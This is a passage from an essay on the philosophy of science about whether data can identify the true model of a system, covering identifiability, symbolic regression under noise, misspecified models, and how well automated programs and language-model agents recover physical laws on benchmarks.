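If the data single out only a class of models, Nolland proposes believing in whatever all the admissible models share. For the doubling rule, this is the set of possible sequences of reports and their probabilities. The models differ on whether the later digits already exist or arise by chance, so he recommends committing to neither, while allowing that there may be a fact of the matter. He calls this position a fallible form of structural realism.

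In *Position*, a paper about interpreting the internal workings of language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of latent variables. They say that identifiability is about "what structure is invariantly identifiable, not about what entities exist". They treat latent variables as convenient coordinates, like Cartesian or polar coordinates on a map. What we can identify also depends on how we can interact with a system. Two iron filings, one magnetised, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Likewise, if the sentiment and topic of texts always change together, no method can separate a language model's representation of one from the other.

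This is sound advice about what to claim, but as a theory of what exists it would be wrong about the parcels, which have separate weights even if nobody ever takes one off the scale. Likewise, the magnet attracted the filing because the filing was magnetised before anyone fetched the magnet. Joshi and colleagues don't deny any of this, since they say they are agnostic about such deeper questions. Their position resembles van Fraassen's, except that the structure they accept includes the effects of interventions. If they believe claims about interventions that nobody will ever carry out, they accept something like Ladyman's modal structure, which is a kind of realism. If they believe only claims about interactions that somebody can perform, their position is much closer to van Fraassen's.

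They also say that we needn't presuppose a true process that generated the data. This is more doubtful, because the theorems depend on there being one. Comon's theorem applies only if the data are linear mixtures of independent sources. Without that assumption, we can still calculate components, just as we can calculate independent percentiles for height and weight, but we have no reason to think they correspond to anything. Nolland's proposal has a related difficulty, because what all the models share depends on which models we admit. If we exclude Werndl's cheat, some random processes may have no deterministic rival, and their randomness would then be a shared feature we should believe in.

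A realist can still take some encouragement from the way these classes change. A new instrument or a new kind of intervention can split a class of models, but it can't merge two classes that earlier evidence had separated. So an observer with a magnet knows more than an observer without one, but the two don't contradict each other. If we could combine every possible interaction, we would get a finest class that didn't depend on any observer's equipment. Combining interactions is straightforward for filings and parcels but harder in quantum mechanics because, as Nolland points out, a finer measurement generally changes the state of the system instead of just revealing more about it.

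## What can be inferred from limited data, or when no candidate model is true?

Identifiability theorems assume that we know the full probability distribution of the data, and they don't establish whether the true model is among the candidates. In practice, scientists have a limited number of noisy readings, and they may never have thought of the true model. Taking more readings helps with the noise, but it doesn't add the true model to the candidates if it is missing.

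### How much noise hides a formula

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, took a known formula, calculated its values at random points and added random errors. They then asked whether one could still identify the formula from these data among all formulas built from operations such as addition, multiplication and exponentials.

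One approach ranks formulas by their probability given the data, which depends on how well a formula fits and how plausible it was beforehand. It bases the prior plausibility on how often each operation appears in a collection of real equations, so formulas with few operations start with an advantage. The most probable formula also gives the shortest total description of the data, as in Rissanen's minimum description length principle.

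When there is a lot of noise, the main rival to the true formula is a constant, which treats all the variation in the readings as noise. The constant takes fewer bits to state, but the true formula saves bits on the readings. Suppose that there are *N* readings, that the true formula's values have variance *v*, and that the noise has variance *s*². Suppose also that the true formula contains *k* adjustable numbers and that its form takes Δ more bits to state than a constant does. On average, the true formula is then more probable than the constant if

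(*N*/2) log₂(1 + *v*/*s*²) > Δ + ((*k* − 1)/2) log₂ *N*

The left side is the number of bits the formula saves on the readings, and the right side is the extra length of the formula and its numbers. For example, if *k* is 3, Δ is 15 bits and there are 100 readings, the right side is 21.6 bits. If the noise is typically as large as the variation in the formula's values, the formula saves 50 bits, so we can expect to recover it. If the noise is twice as large, the formula saves only 16 bits, and the constant is more probable. With 400 readings at this noise level, the formula saves 64 bits and the right side is only 23.6 bits, so we can again expect to recover the formula.

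A third formula may become more probable than the true one at a lower noise level, so this calculation gives only an upper limit on the noise at which the true formula is still the most probable. In tests by Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues, it was close to the real limit. They tested two formulas with between 25 and 400 readings, and generated 40 data sets at each noise level. For one formula with 100 readings, the true formula was the most probable in every data set until the noise reached about 0.6, and in almost none above 2.

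The paper's conclusion that no method can recover the true formula above the limit is correct for someone who has only the data and the same prior plausibilities. But the limit depends partly on what the observer already knows. A physicist might have a theory that makes the formula as plausible as a constant from the start. Δ would then be zero, the right side would fall to 6.6 bits, and 100 readings would be enough even at the higher noise level.

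When the noise is above the limit, the most probable formula still predicts new readings about as well as possible, because nearly all the error comes from the noise. In the example with the higher noise level, a constant's typical error is only 12% larger than the true formula's. Predictions are worst near the limit, relative to those of the true formula. The neural networks that Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues tested for comparison also predicted well at high noise levels, but at low noise levels their errors stopped shrinking, while the recovered formula's errors kept falling with the noise. So nearly optimal prediction is evidence that a formula is true only if the noise is low enough for a false formula to predict noticeably worse.

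Near the limit, many very different formulas can be about equally probable. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, write that this seems to be the norm for real data. They add that with unlimited data the true formula becomes the most probable whatever the prior plausibilities, as long as it is a candidate and its prior probability isn't zero. So in practice, a data set may not single out a formula even when the formula is identifiable.

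How people process the readings also affects whether they can find the true equation. In *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations*, Cabanas-Tirapu, Cobo-Lopez and colleagues (2025) studied equations for rates of change, such as those for populations of predators and prey. When they estimated the rates from differences between successive readings, they couldn't find the true equation if there was even a little noise. When they instead calculated the values each candidate equation implied over time and compared them with the raw readings, they could recover it at much higher noise levels.

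Some facts about a system can be inferred even when its exact formula can't be. Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues (2026), in *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression*, simulated two quantities, *x* and *y*, where *x* affects *y* but *y* doesn't affect *x*. At the two highest noise levels, the true formulas could not be recovered, but nearly all the plausible formulas for *y* included *x*, and hardly any of those for *x* included *y*. Moderate noise could also be better than very little. The noise disturbed the quantities themselves, so with very little of it *x* stayed within a narrow range, where an approximate formula fitted as well as the true one.

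Even unlimited, perfect data are not enough to answer some questions. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2026) studied the rates at which patterns in a changing system oscillate, grow or decay. They proved that, without certain conditions on the system, no procedure that simply improves as one supply of data grows is guaranteed to find these rates.

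### Forecasters who come to agree

If the data don't settle on one model, they may still lead different observers to the same predictions. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about this, which Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, take as their starting point. Suppose that Alice and Bob forecast the same endless series of observations and update their probabilities as it unfolds. The theorem has one main condition:

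- *Condition.* Bob gives a positive probability to every event to which Alice gives a positive probability, including events that concern the whole endless series.
- *Conclusion.* With probability 1 by Alice's own lights, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob both think that a coin lands heads either 50% or 70% of the time. Alice starts out 90% confident in 50% and Bob 90% confident in 70%, but their forecasts will converge after enough tosses. The forecasts of a third person who is certain that the figure is 60% will never converge with theirs. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

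The condition is demanding because it covers the whole endless series. Suppose Bob instead considers every long-run share of heads from 0 to 100% equally likely. He then gives zero probability to any exact share, including one half. If the coin is fair, his forecasts for the next toss will still approach Alice's. But she will become nearly certain that the long-run share is exactly half, while he will continue to give that zero probability. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the name *weak merging* for agreement that extends only to the next observation.

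*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) explains that, on the usual interpretation, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem shows only that Alice *believes* the forecasts will converge, not that she is right. If something happens that she considered impossible, the theorem guarantees nothing.

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction addresses this problem by excluding as little as possible. His ideal forecaster considers every probability distribution that a program can calculate. It gives each distribution *μ* a starting weight of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)), where *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and forecasts with the weighted average. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain how well this works. If the data really come from a computable distribution *μ*, then

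total expected error ≤ *K*(*μ*) ln 2

where the error at each step is a squared distance between the forecaster's probabilities and the true ones. For a distribution with a 100-bit program, the total over an endless series is at most about 69. An endless sum of errors can stay below 69 only if the errors shrink towards zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that Solomonoff's forecasts merge with those of every computable distribution in Blackwell and Dubins's strong sense.

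Nobody can run this forecaster exactly, because its probabilities are uncomputable. The bound also depends on the programming language, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a bad enough choice of language can make the bound arbitrarily large. Still, if the data follow some computable distribution, the result nearly guarantees that anyone who starts with an open enough mind will eventually predict well.

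More data doesn't guarantee that observers will come to believe the same model. Evidence changes the relative probability of two models only if they gave different probabilities to what happened. Someone who starts out thinking that two parcels are twice as likely to weigh 2 and 3 kilograms as 1 and 4 will still think so after weighing them together a million times.

The disagreement can be about something as basic as whether chance exists. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that Solomonoff's forecaster can average over random sources or over deterministic programs alone, and that the forecasts are essentially the same either way. Suppose two observers use these two methods to forecast the tosses of a fair coin. The first considers random sources and soon settles on "a fair coin". The second considers only deterministic programs, and at every stage many of these reproduce all the tosses so far.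 Programs with about half of the remaining weight print heads next, so the second observer also gives heads a probability of about one half. Each toss then eliminates about half of the remaining weight, so the second observer never settles on a model, even though its forecasts agree with the first observer's.

Rathmanner and Hutter accept this because they consider accurate prediction the main aim and don't think it requires identifying the true distribution. That position is reasonable for someone placing bets, but it means that even complete agreement between forecasters is not evidence for the uniqueness claim.

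### When the truth is not on the list

A set of candidate models is *misspecified* if none of them is true. Robert Berk in 1966 and Halbert White in 1982 worked out what happens as data accumulate in this case. Under fairly mild conditions, estimation tends to the candidate closest to the distribution of the data. "Closest" means that the candidate's probabilities *q* minimise

Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*)

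where *p* stands for the true probabilities. This is the average number of extra bits of surprise that someone suffers by relying on *q* instead of *p*. Berk showed that the probabilities of a Bayesian, who updates them as evidence comes in, pile up on the closest candidate, or on several if they tie. White showed that the candidate that makes the data most probable also tends to the closest one, if there is only one.

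Suppose that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but an observer considers only two models, in which the probability of heads is 50% or 80%. Encoding the tosses takes on average 0.029 more bits per toss with the 50% model than with the true probability, and 0.151 more with the 80% model. After 1,000 tosses, the evidence will favour the 50% model by about 122 bits, so the observer will be practically certain of it even though it is false.

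In that example, the closest candidate depends only on the coin, but it can also depend on where the observer looks. Suppose that *y* = *x*² and an observer fits a straight line by minimizing the average squared error, which finds the closest candidate if the noise is Gaussian and equally large everywhere. The slope of the best line is the covariance of *x* and *y* divided by the variance of *x*, and the line passes through the averages of *x* and *y*. If the observer samples *x* evenly from 0 to 1, the covariance and variance are both 1/12 and the averages are 1/2 and 1/3, so the line is *y* = *x* − 1/6. If the observer samples *x* evenly from 0 to 2, the covariance is 2/3, the variance is 1/3, and the averages are 1 and 4/3, so the line is *y* = 2*x* − 2/3.

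| Where the observer looked | Best straight line | Prediction at *x* = 3 (true value 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | *x* − 1/6 | 2.83 |
| 0 to 2 | 2*x* − 2/3 | 5.33 |
| 1 to 2 | 3*x* − 13/6 | 6.83 |

Anyone who samples the same range and measures error in the same way will get the same line, so the result doesn't depend on personal preference. But the lines can't be converted into one another as times and distances can in relativity, because someone who has only the first line can't work out the second, while someone who knows the parabola can work out all three. If the candidates had included parabolas, every range would have led to *y* = *x*². A best fit that changes with the range is therefore a warning that the true model may be missing from the candidates.

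With limited data, an observer may choose a straight line even when the parabola is a candidate. Suppose the noise is typically 0.5 and the parabola takes ten more bits to describe than the line. On the range from 0 to 1, the observer needs about 630 readings before the parabola gives the shorter total description. On the range from 0 to 2, where the curve bends further from any line, about 46 readings are enough.

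### All models are wrong

The statistician George Box wrote in 1979 that "all models are wrong but some are useful". The three straight lines fit this description, since each is false but works in its own range. In *Frequentism-as-model*, Hennig (2020) finds Box's remark misleading because it implies that a model could in principle be true. He regards mathematical models as thought constructs people use to communicate about reality. He accepts that some reality is independent of observers, since nobody can make the world however they like, but thinks we can access it only through our own perceptions and what others tell us.

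Hennig largely agrees with the statistician Laurie Davies, who believes that a sample of water contains a true amount of copper but not that a statistical model of the measurements has a true parameter value. For Davies, a model is adequate if the data it typically generates look like the real data. Someone has to decide what "look like" means. Suppose a series alternates between runs of fifty 0s and runs of fifty 1s. A fair coin is as likely to produce this series as any other series of the same length. We would reject the coin model if we looked at the lengths of the runs, but not if we looked only at the share of 1s.

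This is a good account of how statisticians choose probability models, and it fits Höltgen and Williamson's doubts about true probabilities. But even if a model is a thought construct, the claims people use it to make about the world can be true or false. Someone who uses the line *x* − 1/6 to claim that *y* rises at a constant rate is wrong about *y*.

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi proposed a more practical response in their 2013 paper "Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics". They argued that a candidate's high probability is only relative to the other candidates, so statisticians should also test the model itself. They can simulate data from the fitted model and check whether the real data look similar. The observer who was practically certain that the coin was fair would find about 600 heads in 1,000 real tosses, but a fair coin gives 600 or more heads in fewer than one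 in a billion such runs. Someone who had fitted a line to the parabola would notice that the readings lay above the line at both ends and below it in the middle.

Checks like these can expose a wrong model even when it predicts better than the true one. Guimerà and colleagues simulated an ecosystem in which air temperature depended on sunlight and on its own previous value, and in turn affected photosynthesis and respiration. Their method works best when effects come at least one time step after their causes, but here some effects appeared within the same step. The equation it chose for temperature left out sunlight and used photosynthesis and respiration instead. It predicted temperature better than the true mechanism did, because photosynthesis and respiration, being effects of temperature, carried information about its random disturbances. But the equation's errors depended on the quantities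 in it, which should not happen if an equation is complete. The same check also flagged the equation for photosynthesis, which was partly wrong, but not the one for respiration, which was nearly right.

A model that passes such checks may still be false, since it may differ from the truth in a way nobody has tested. The checks are valuable because they can show that more candidate models are needed, even when nobody knows the true model.

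### Is approximate truth enough?

Scientific realists usually claim only that successful theories are approximately true, so they can accept Box's remark. But a model can be close to the truth in one respect and far from it in another. Between 0 and 1, the line *x* − 1/6 typically differs from the parabola by only 0.07, yet it gives negative values of *y* when *x* is near 0, and *y* is never negative. Similarly, the equation chosen for temperature matched the values very closely but was wrong about the causes.

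Counting what a theory gets right doesn't help much, because the count depends on the terms used to describe the world, as the philosopher David Miller showed in the 1970s. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Alice says it is cold, rainy and windy, and Bob says it is cold, dry and still. Alice makes one mistake and Bob makes three. Now call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Bob's weather is cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan, so he now makes one mistake. Alice's is cold and neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan, so she makes three.

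The two vocabularies can express the same facts, but who counts as closer to the truth depends on which one we use. To say that Alice really is closer, a realist has to hold that "rainy" is a better variable than "Minnesotan", which is a form of the privilege claim. Lewis would say that rain is more natural. A realist could also point out that a rain gauge responds to rain whatever the temperature, but this argument, like the one about tapping the spring with a hammer, depends on how the system interacts with other things.

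Approximate truth is much less of a problem for a single quantity. If a litre of water contains 2 milligrams of copper and a chemist reports 2.1, the report is approximately true in the clear sense that it is off by only 0.1 milligrams. Claims about which quantity affects which can be exactly true even when the formula is wrong, as in the simulation with *x* and *y*.

Realists can also defend a whole theory as approximately true if a better theory explains why it worked. For example, the parabola implies that the best line over the range from 0 to *L* has slope *L* and a typical error of about *L*²/13. General relativity likewise explains why Newton's law works so well for most planets and less well for Mercury. But scientists can use this defence only once they have the better theory. Someone who has data only for *x* between 0 and 1, with enough noise to hide the curve, can't tell from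 the line how far beyond 1 it will hold.

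## What have automated modelling programs recovered?

For decades, computer scientists have tested programs that build models. Unlike most scientists, they usually know which equations produced the data, often because they simulated the system themselves. They can therefore check whether a program found those equations or only predicted well with different ones. The result also depends on choices people made beforehand, such as the program's variables, the building blocks for its equations and the test a good equation must pass.

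### Newton's laws as an input

*Reasoning about nonlinear system identification* (Bradley, Easley and Stolle, 2001) presents PRET as a tool for engineers. The program produces differential equations, which are rules for how fast quantities change. The user enters observations, can suggest which forces might be at work, and sets how closely the model has to match the data. PRET then combines the suggestions using laws its designers built in, such as Newton's laws for mechanical systems and Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits.

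In one example, the user describes two masses on springs, states that they have two positions, the first of which oscillates, and suggests nine possible force terms. PRET's first candidate implies that the mass never moves, so PRET rejects it within a fraction of a second. Other candidates take about five minutes each because PRET has to search for parameter values that fit the data. It eventually finds a model that matches the measured position to within 1% for two minutes.

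PRET worked on the principle that "any model that cannot be proved wrong is right", and it returned the first adequate model it found. A different tolerance, or the same suggestions in a different order, could have produced a different model of the same springs. This approach suited engineers, who want the smallest model that is accurate enough for the job, but PRET's output was never meant to be the one correct description of the system.

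### A search for something that stays constant

For their 2009 paper "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data", Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson filmed real pendulums and oscillators. From this data, their program found formulas for energy and other laws of motion. They wrote that it did so without prior knowledge of physics, but people had chosen the measured quantities and a set of building blocks, such as addition, multiplication and sines. The program combined these at random and repeatedly altered the most successful formulas.

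It looked for quantities that stay constant as a system moves. Since a formula such as *x* − *x* is constant for any system, the program needed a stricter test. The mass on a spring shows how the test worked. At position 3 and velocity 4, the position is rising at rate 4 and the velocity is falling at rate 3, so the velocity changes by −3/4 for each unit of position. A candidate formula *f* has to imply the same ratio:

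−(slope of *f* in *x*) / (slope of *f* in *v*) = −3/4

For *x*² + *v*², the slopes are 6 and 8, so it passes. For *x* + *v*, both slopes are 1 and the ratio is −1, so it fails.

Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer objected that this criterion already contained the physics. In Hamiltonian mechanics, the position of a unit mass changes at a rate equal to the slope of the energy with respect to *v*, and its velocity changes at a rate equal to minus the slope with respect to *x*. Dividing one equation by the other gives the test above. This is a fair objection to the claim that the program used no physics, but the program still had to find the energy formula, which is fairly long for a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another).

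The test also doesn't single out energy, because the amplitude of the spring and the square of its energy are constant too, so both pass. Schmidt and Lipson's program returned a short list of formulas in which the longer ones were more accurate, much as Gaines had proposed in the 1970s. People then recognised the familiar formula in the list.

### Short equations in the right variables

In 2016 Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced a faster method called SINDy, short for "sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics". The user chooses the variables and a library of possible terms, such as *x*, *x*² and *xy*. The program looks for a weighted sum of a few terms that matches each variable's rate of change. One of their examples was Lorenz's weather equations, which have three variables. A library of all products of three variables up to total degree five has 56 terms, which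 makes 168 possible terms across the three equations. Lorenz's equations use seven of these, and SINDy found those seven.

The method works only if the true rules are short in the chosen variables. Suppose an instrument attached to the spring outputs *u* = *e*ˣ instead of the position *x*. Then *u* changes at rate *uv*, which is in the library, but *v* changes at rate −ln *u*, which is not. SINDy could only approximate the logarithm with a sum of powers. The pairs (*x*, *v*) and (*u*, *v*) can be converted exactly into each other, so *x* works better than *u* only because the library lacks logarithms.

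A recent program also depends on what researchers give it. In *From Data to Model Structure* (2026), Veldhuis, van Wermeskerken and colleagues supplied the recorded levels of each important quantity in a system and seven operations for building equations. The program recovered the structure of models of a cooling cup of tea and of predators and prey, but only partly recovered a model of a company's workforce, production and inventory.

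### How many variables are in a video?

In "Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data" (2022), Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues tried to find a system's variables from video instead of choosing them in advance. They trained a neural network to predict the next frames from the previous ones, then estimated the fewest numbers that could carry the information it used. Physicists describe a double pendulum with four variables: two angles and the speeds at which they change. Working only from pixels, the program came close, with an estimate of about 4.7.

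The program produced four variables for the double pendulum. Two corresponded loosely to the angles, and the researchers couldn't identify the other two. When they restarted the program from different random settings, it produced the same number of variables, but not the same ones.

We would expect this from the identifiability theorems, since a smooth, reversible change of variables preserves the number of variables but little else. If each set of variables predicts equally well, the experiment is some evidence for the uniqueness claim but none for the privilege claim. People still chose the camera, the systems and the aim of predicting the next frames, but these choices did not favour angles over other variables.

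### A network that predicts orbits

More recent experiments have tested what a neural network learns when it is trained only to predict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It learned to predict the next positions from earlier ones, and its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems not in its training data.

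To find out whether the model had learned Newtonian gravity, researchers trained it further on examples of the force on a planet and recorded the forces it predicted elsewhere. Another program searched for a formula that summarised these predictions. Newton's force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When a simple method predicted the forces from the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

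Missing information in the orbits probably doesn't explain the whole failure. Orbits alone don't determine the forces, because if a planet were ten times heavier, the sun would pull it ten times harder, but it would follow nearly the same orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test orbit in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was still nothing like Newton's.

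They trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks seem to group boards partly by which moves are legal next. Causal states would separate more of the boards, because two boards with the same legal moves now may lead to different games later.

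Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received an orbit with 10 of its 450 force values, without being told that they were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The models' training text surely included Newton's law, so a model can be trained on a law and still fail to apply it where it is relevant.

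### Kepler's variables or Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that small changes to the network make a large difference. Vafa's team had rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values and treated these as separate symbols, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, which it did badly. Liu and colleagues used exact coordinates instead. They also varied how many past positions the network was given, and added noise to those positions during training so that it learned to cope with its own errors.

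They then tested how accurately a simple linear formula could read various quantities from the network's internal activity. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Past positions the network sees | Score for force | Score for the shape of the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | worse |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | better |

When given two of the planet's positions, the network calculated something very close to Newton's gravitational force. When given a hundred, it fitted an ellipse to the planet's path, as Kepler had, and extended the curve. Liu and colleagues describe the first network as a physicist and the second as a curve-fitter.

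That seems too harsh on the second network. Liu and colleagues simulated a single planet and a fixed sun of constant strength. In that situation, the planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it, and vice versa, so each description can be translated into the other, as with the mass on the spring. The two descriptions would no longer be equivalent if a second heavy planet pulled on the first, because Newton's rule would still apply but the path would no longer be an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar conditions like these.

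The researchers also relied on physics when they restricted the network to two positions. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's current and previous positions are enough to determine the next if the time between them is short. A comparison based only on predictions would have favoured the network that found ellipses.

### A thousand networks and two kinds of mechanics

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, tested whether programs that study the same data independently end up with the same theory. They trained many copies of a network that differed only in their random starting weights. For each physical system, a copy learned a function *S* of position and velocity. It predicted acceleration by adding up some of 172 expressions built from the slopes and curvatures of *S*, and it had to use the same mixture for every system.

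The Hamiltonian and Lagrangian forms of mechanics both fit this design. For the mass on the spring, the Hamiltonian function is (*v*² + *x*²)/2, and the negative of its slope in *x* gives the correct acceleration, −*x*. The Lagrangian function is (*v*² − *x*²)/2. Dividing its slope in *x* by its curvature in *v*, which is 1, also gives −*x*.

The answer to the title's question was a qualified yes. One copy given data only from the spring gave significant weight to about 42 expressions where one would have been enough, but most of them were strongly correlated. When Fu and colleagues summarised what 50 copies calculated for a given system, most of the summaries were also strongly correlated. They report that for the simpler systems the summary mainly reflects the true acceleration, which every successful copy has to predict, so this correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.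 The functions *S* varied much more, with contours that were ellipses in some copies and hyperbolas in others.

The researchers also trained 1,000 copies of the program on a growing set of systems. Over 90% of the copies learned a function of the Hamiltonian type when they had seen only a spring or a pendulum, but most switched to the Lagrangian type once the set included gravity and a spring whose mass moves at close to the speed of light.

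The fast spring shows why, because its momentum is not proportional to its velocity at high speed. The Hamiltonian rule gives the rate of change of momentum, which is minus the slope of the Hamiltonian in *x*. At 60% of the speed of light, the true acceleration is −0.512*x*, but a copy that used this rule with velocities would predict −*x*, nearly twice the correct value. The Lagrangian rule gives the right answer because it divides by the Lagrangian's curvature in *v*, which has risen to 1/0.512 at that speed.

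Fu and colleagues concluded that the Lagrangian was the only remaining accurate theory that the network could express. But they acknowledge that the data ruled out the Hamiltonian, because the network received velocities and the Hamiltonian form needs momenta. If they had recorded momenta, the result might well have been different. The copies agreed on one formulation partly because people had chosen the same variables for all of them.

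### Laws that no textbook contains

Language models can now propose equations, test them with code and revise them. Xia, Sun and Liu (2025), in *SR-Scientist*, found that an agent working this way beat earlier methods by 6 to 35 percentage points on problems from four sciences. But a language model may simply reproduce a famous equation from its training data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that many standard tests can't distinguish this from discovery, so newer tests use unpublished laws.

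NewtonBench is a set of 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, in which an agent chooses its own experiments and has to recover an altered version of a known law (*Model Discovery Agent*, 2026). For instance, gravity may weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. The agent already knows the relevant variables (*LLM-AutoSciLab*, 2026). Even so, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *DiscoverPhysics* that leading models at first solved only about 30% of the complex tasks, and about half as many when the measurements contained a little noise.

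Wiemann and colleagues hid more of the structure. They simulated 22 worlds with features such as invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that change over time. A language model agent released test particles, watched how they moved, then submitted a program that predicted their paths and a written explanation. To pass, it needed accurate predictions and an explanation that another language model scored highly against an expert's marking guide. The best of eleven models passed in about half the worlds, and consistently failed in those with hidden structure. The model that predicted most accurately did not give the best explanations.

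*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 118 problems from current research. In one version, fourteen models received real data and tried to improve on the published formulas. The strongest, GPT-6, roughly matched the best published formula on average. The researchers scored each formula separately for its fit to new data and for its scientific validity, such as whether it respected known physical limits. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more valid in 53.6% of cases, counting ties as half, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance. In one nuclear physics problem, a model got its best fit by adding a peak that doesn't exist.

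In the other version, the researchers added new terms to a published formula and used the result to simulate experiments. GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law in 42% of the problems. Memory helped models recover the published part, which they did in 92% of attempts on formulas that all of them could recite without seeing any data, and in 61% on formulas that none could. But they recovered the complete law in only 12% to 13% of attempts in both groups. For the law describing how a liquid absorbs light, all fourteen models found the published part but none found the complete law.

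These scores may soon be out of date, because models are improving quickly. GPT-6 scored 72 out of 100 for recovering hidden structure, while GPT-5.5, an earlier model from the same company, scored 58.

### Eighty systems with hidden parts

*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), the broadest of these tests, generated 80 simulated systems in 20 fields, including ecology, chemistry and networks. An agent was told which quantities it could measure and control, but not how many latent variables there were or which measurements were useless. It had a limited budget for experiments, which could include pushing a variable or holding it fixed. It then wrote its model in a simple programming language, and a standard program estimated the model's parameters.

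Ji and colleagues judged each model only by its predictions for new experiments, including starting conditions outside the usual range, new interventions and much longer runs. For most systems, a model passed if its typical error was below a tenth of the system's variation. GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other AI models solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 systems without randomness, GPT 6 Astra solved 39, while older methods, including versions of SINDy, together solved 14.

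In most failures, the agent had collected enough data but had written down the wrong kind of model. The nine agents failed 490 times, and in 268 of those cases the true equations passed once the standard program had estimated their parameters from the agent's own experiments, starting from random guesses.

An agent could also find the right connections and still fail. In one network of twelve parts, GPT and DeepSeek both correctly identified which parts affected which. GPT passed by describing the effects with curves that levelled off, while DeepSeek used straight lines and had ten times the error. A correct causal graph is an important part of a model, but it doesn't specify the strength or form of each effect.

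### The same predictions from different equations

Of the 230 models that passed Ji and colleagues' tests, 224 (97%) contained different terms from the true equations. Of them, 200 used a different type of formula for at least one effect, and 25 had a different number of latent variables.

This figure doesn't show how many were wrong. Some may be the true equations written in another form. Others are probably close approximations, since many functions have similar shapes. For example, 1 − *e*⁻ˣ and tanh(0.8*x*) both rise from 0 and level off at 1, and for positive *x* they never differ by more than 0.06. A model that used the wrong one could easily pass a test that allows errors of a tenth.

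A few models had more basic errors. In one ecosystem, two populations each fed on a hidden resource that the other population depleted. GPT found that there were two resources and passed with an error of 0.091, but its model was wrong about which population depleted which resource. Although the model predicted the populations well under new conditions, it could mislead a biologist who wanted to protect one of the resources.

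When programs returned the textbook equations, people had usually supplied much of the knowledge needed to find them. Schmidt and Lipson's program had a test for conserved quantities, SINDy had suitable variables and a suitable library of candidate terms, and the network that found Newton's force received only two past positions as input. Having the right variables is not always enough, though. When Ji and colleagues let four agents measure every latent variable in 18 systems, the number of successes rose only from 8 to 17 out of 72.

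Knowledge of a related system also helped. In another experiment, agents sometimes began with a model of a different system. When the new system shared a mechanism with that one, agents solved it in 15 of 42 attempts if they started with a correct model and in 5 of 64 if they didn't. When the new system lacked that mechanism, a correct model made little difference: agents solved it in 2 of 42 attempts with one and in 1 of 64 without. So agents didn't succeed merely because they had seen a well-written model.

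More varied evidence can also narrow the choice of models without anyone supplying the answer. When Fu and colleagues added three more systems, the number of significant expressions one of their networks used for the spring fell from 20 to 6, because the others didn't work for every system. Tests under new conditions can also reveal flaws in models that fit the original data well. In one of Ji and colleagues' ecosystems, DeepSeek replaced its first model with one whose error on the data it had collected was 76% lower. The new model lacked a term to keep one population from growing without limit. When the test began with more animals than in any of DeepSeek's experiments, the predicted population grew out of control, and the error rose from 0.29 to 126.

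## Do neural networks trained separately come to represent the world alike?

When Fu and colleagues trained a thousand copies of a network on the same mechanics, most learned the Lagrangian form, partly because every copy was given velocities instead of momenta. Such agreement can often be explained either by the system itself or by what the networks' inputs had in common. It is much weaker evidence about the system when the shared inputs could have produced it.

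The theorems on shared latent variables give conditions under which two observers' concepts must match, but only experiments can show how closely the concepts of real networks match. If experiments find a match, the networks may have learned about the same world. They may also have similar designs or have learned from similar data, or the measure of agreement may give high scores to almost anything.

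### Pictures and captions

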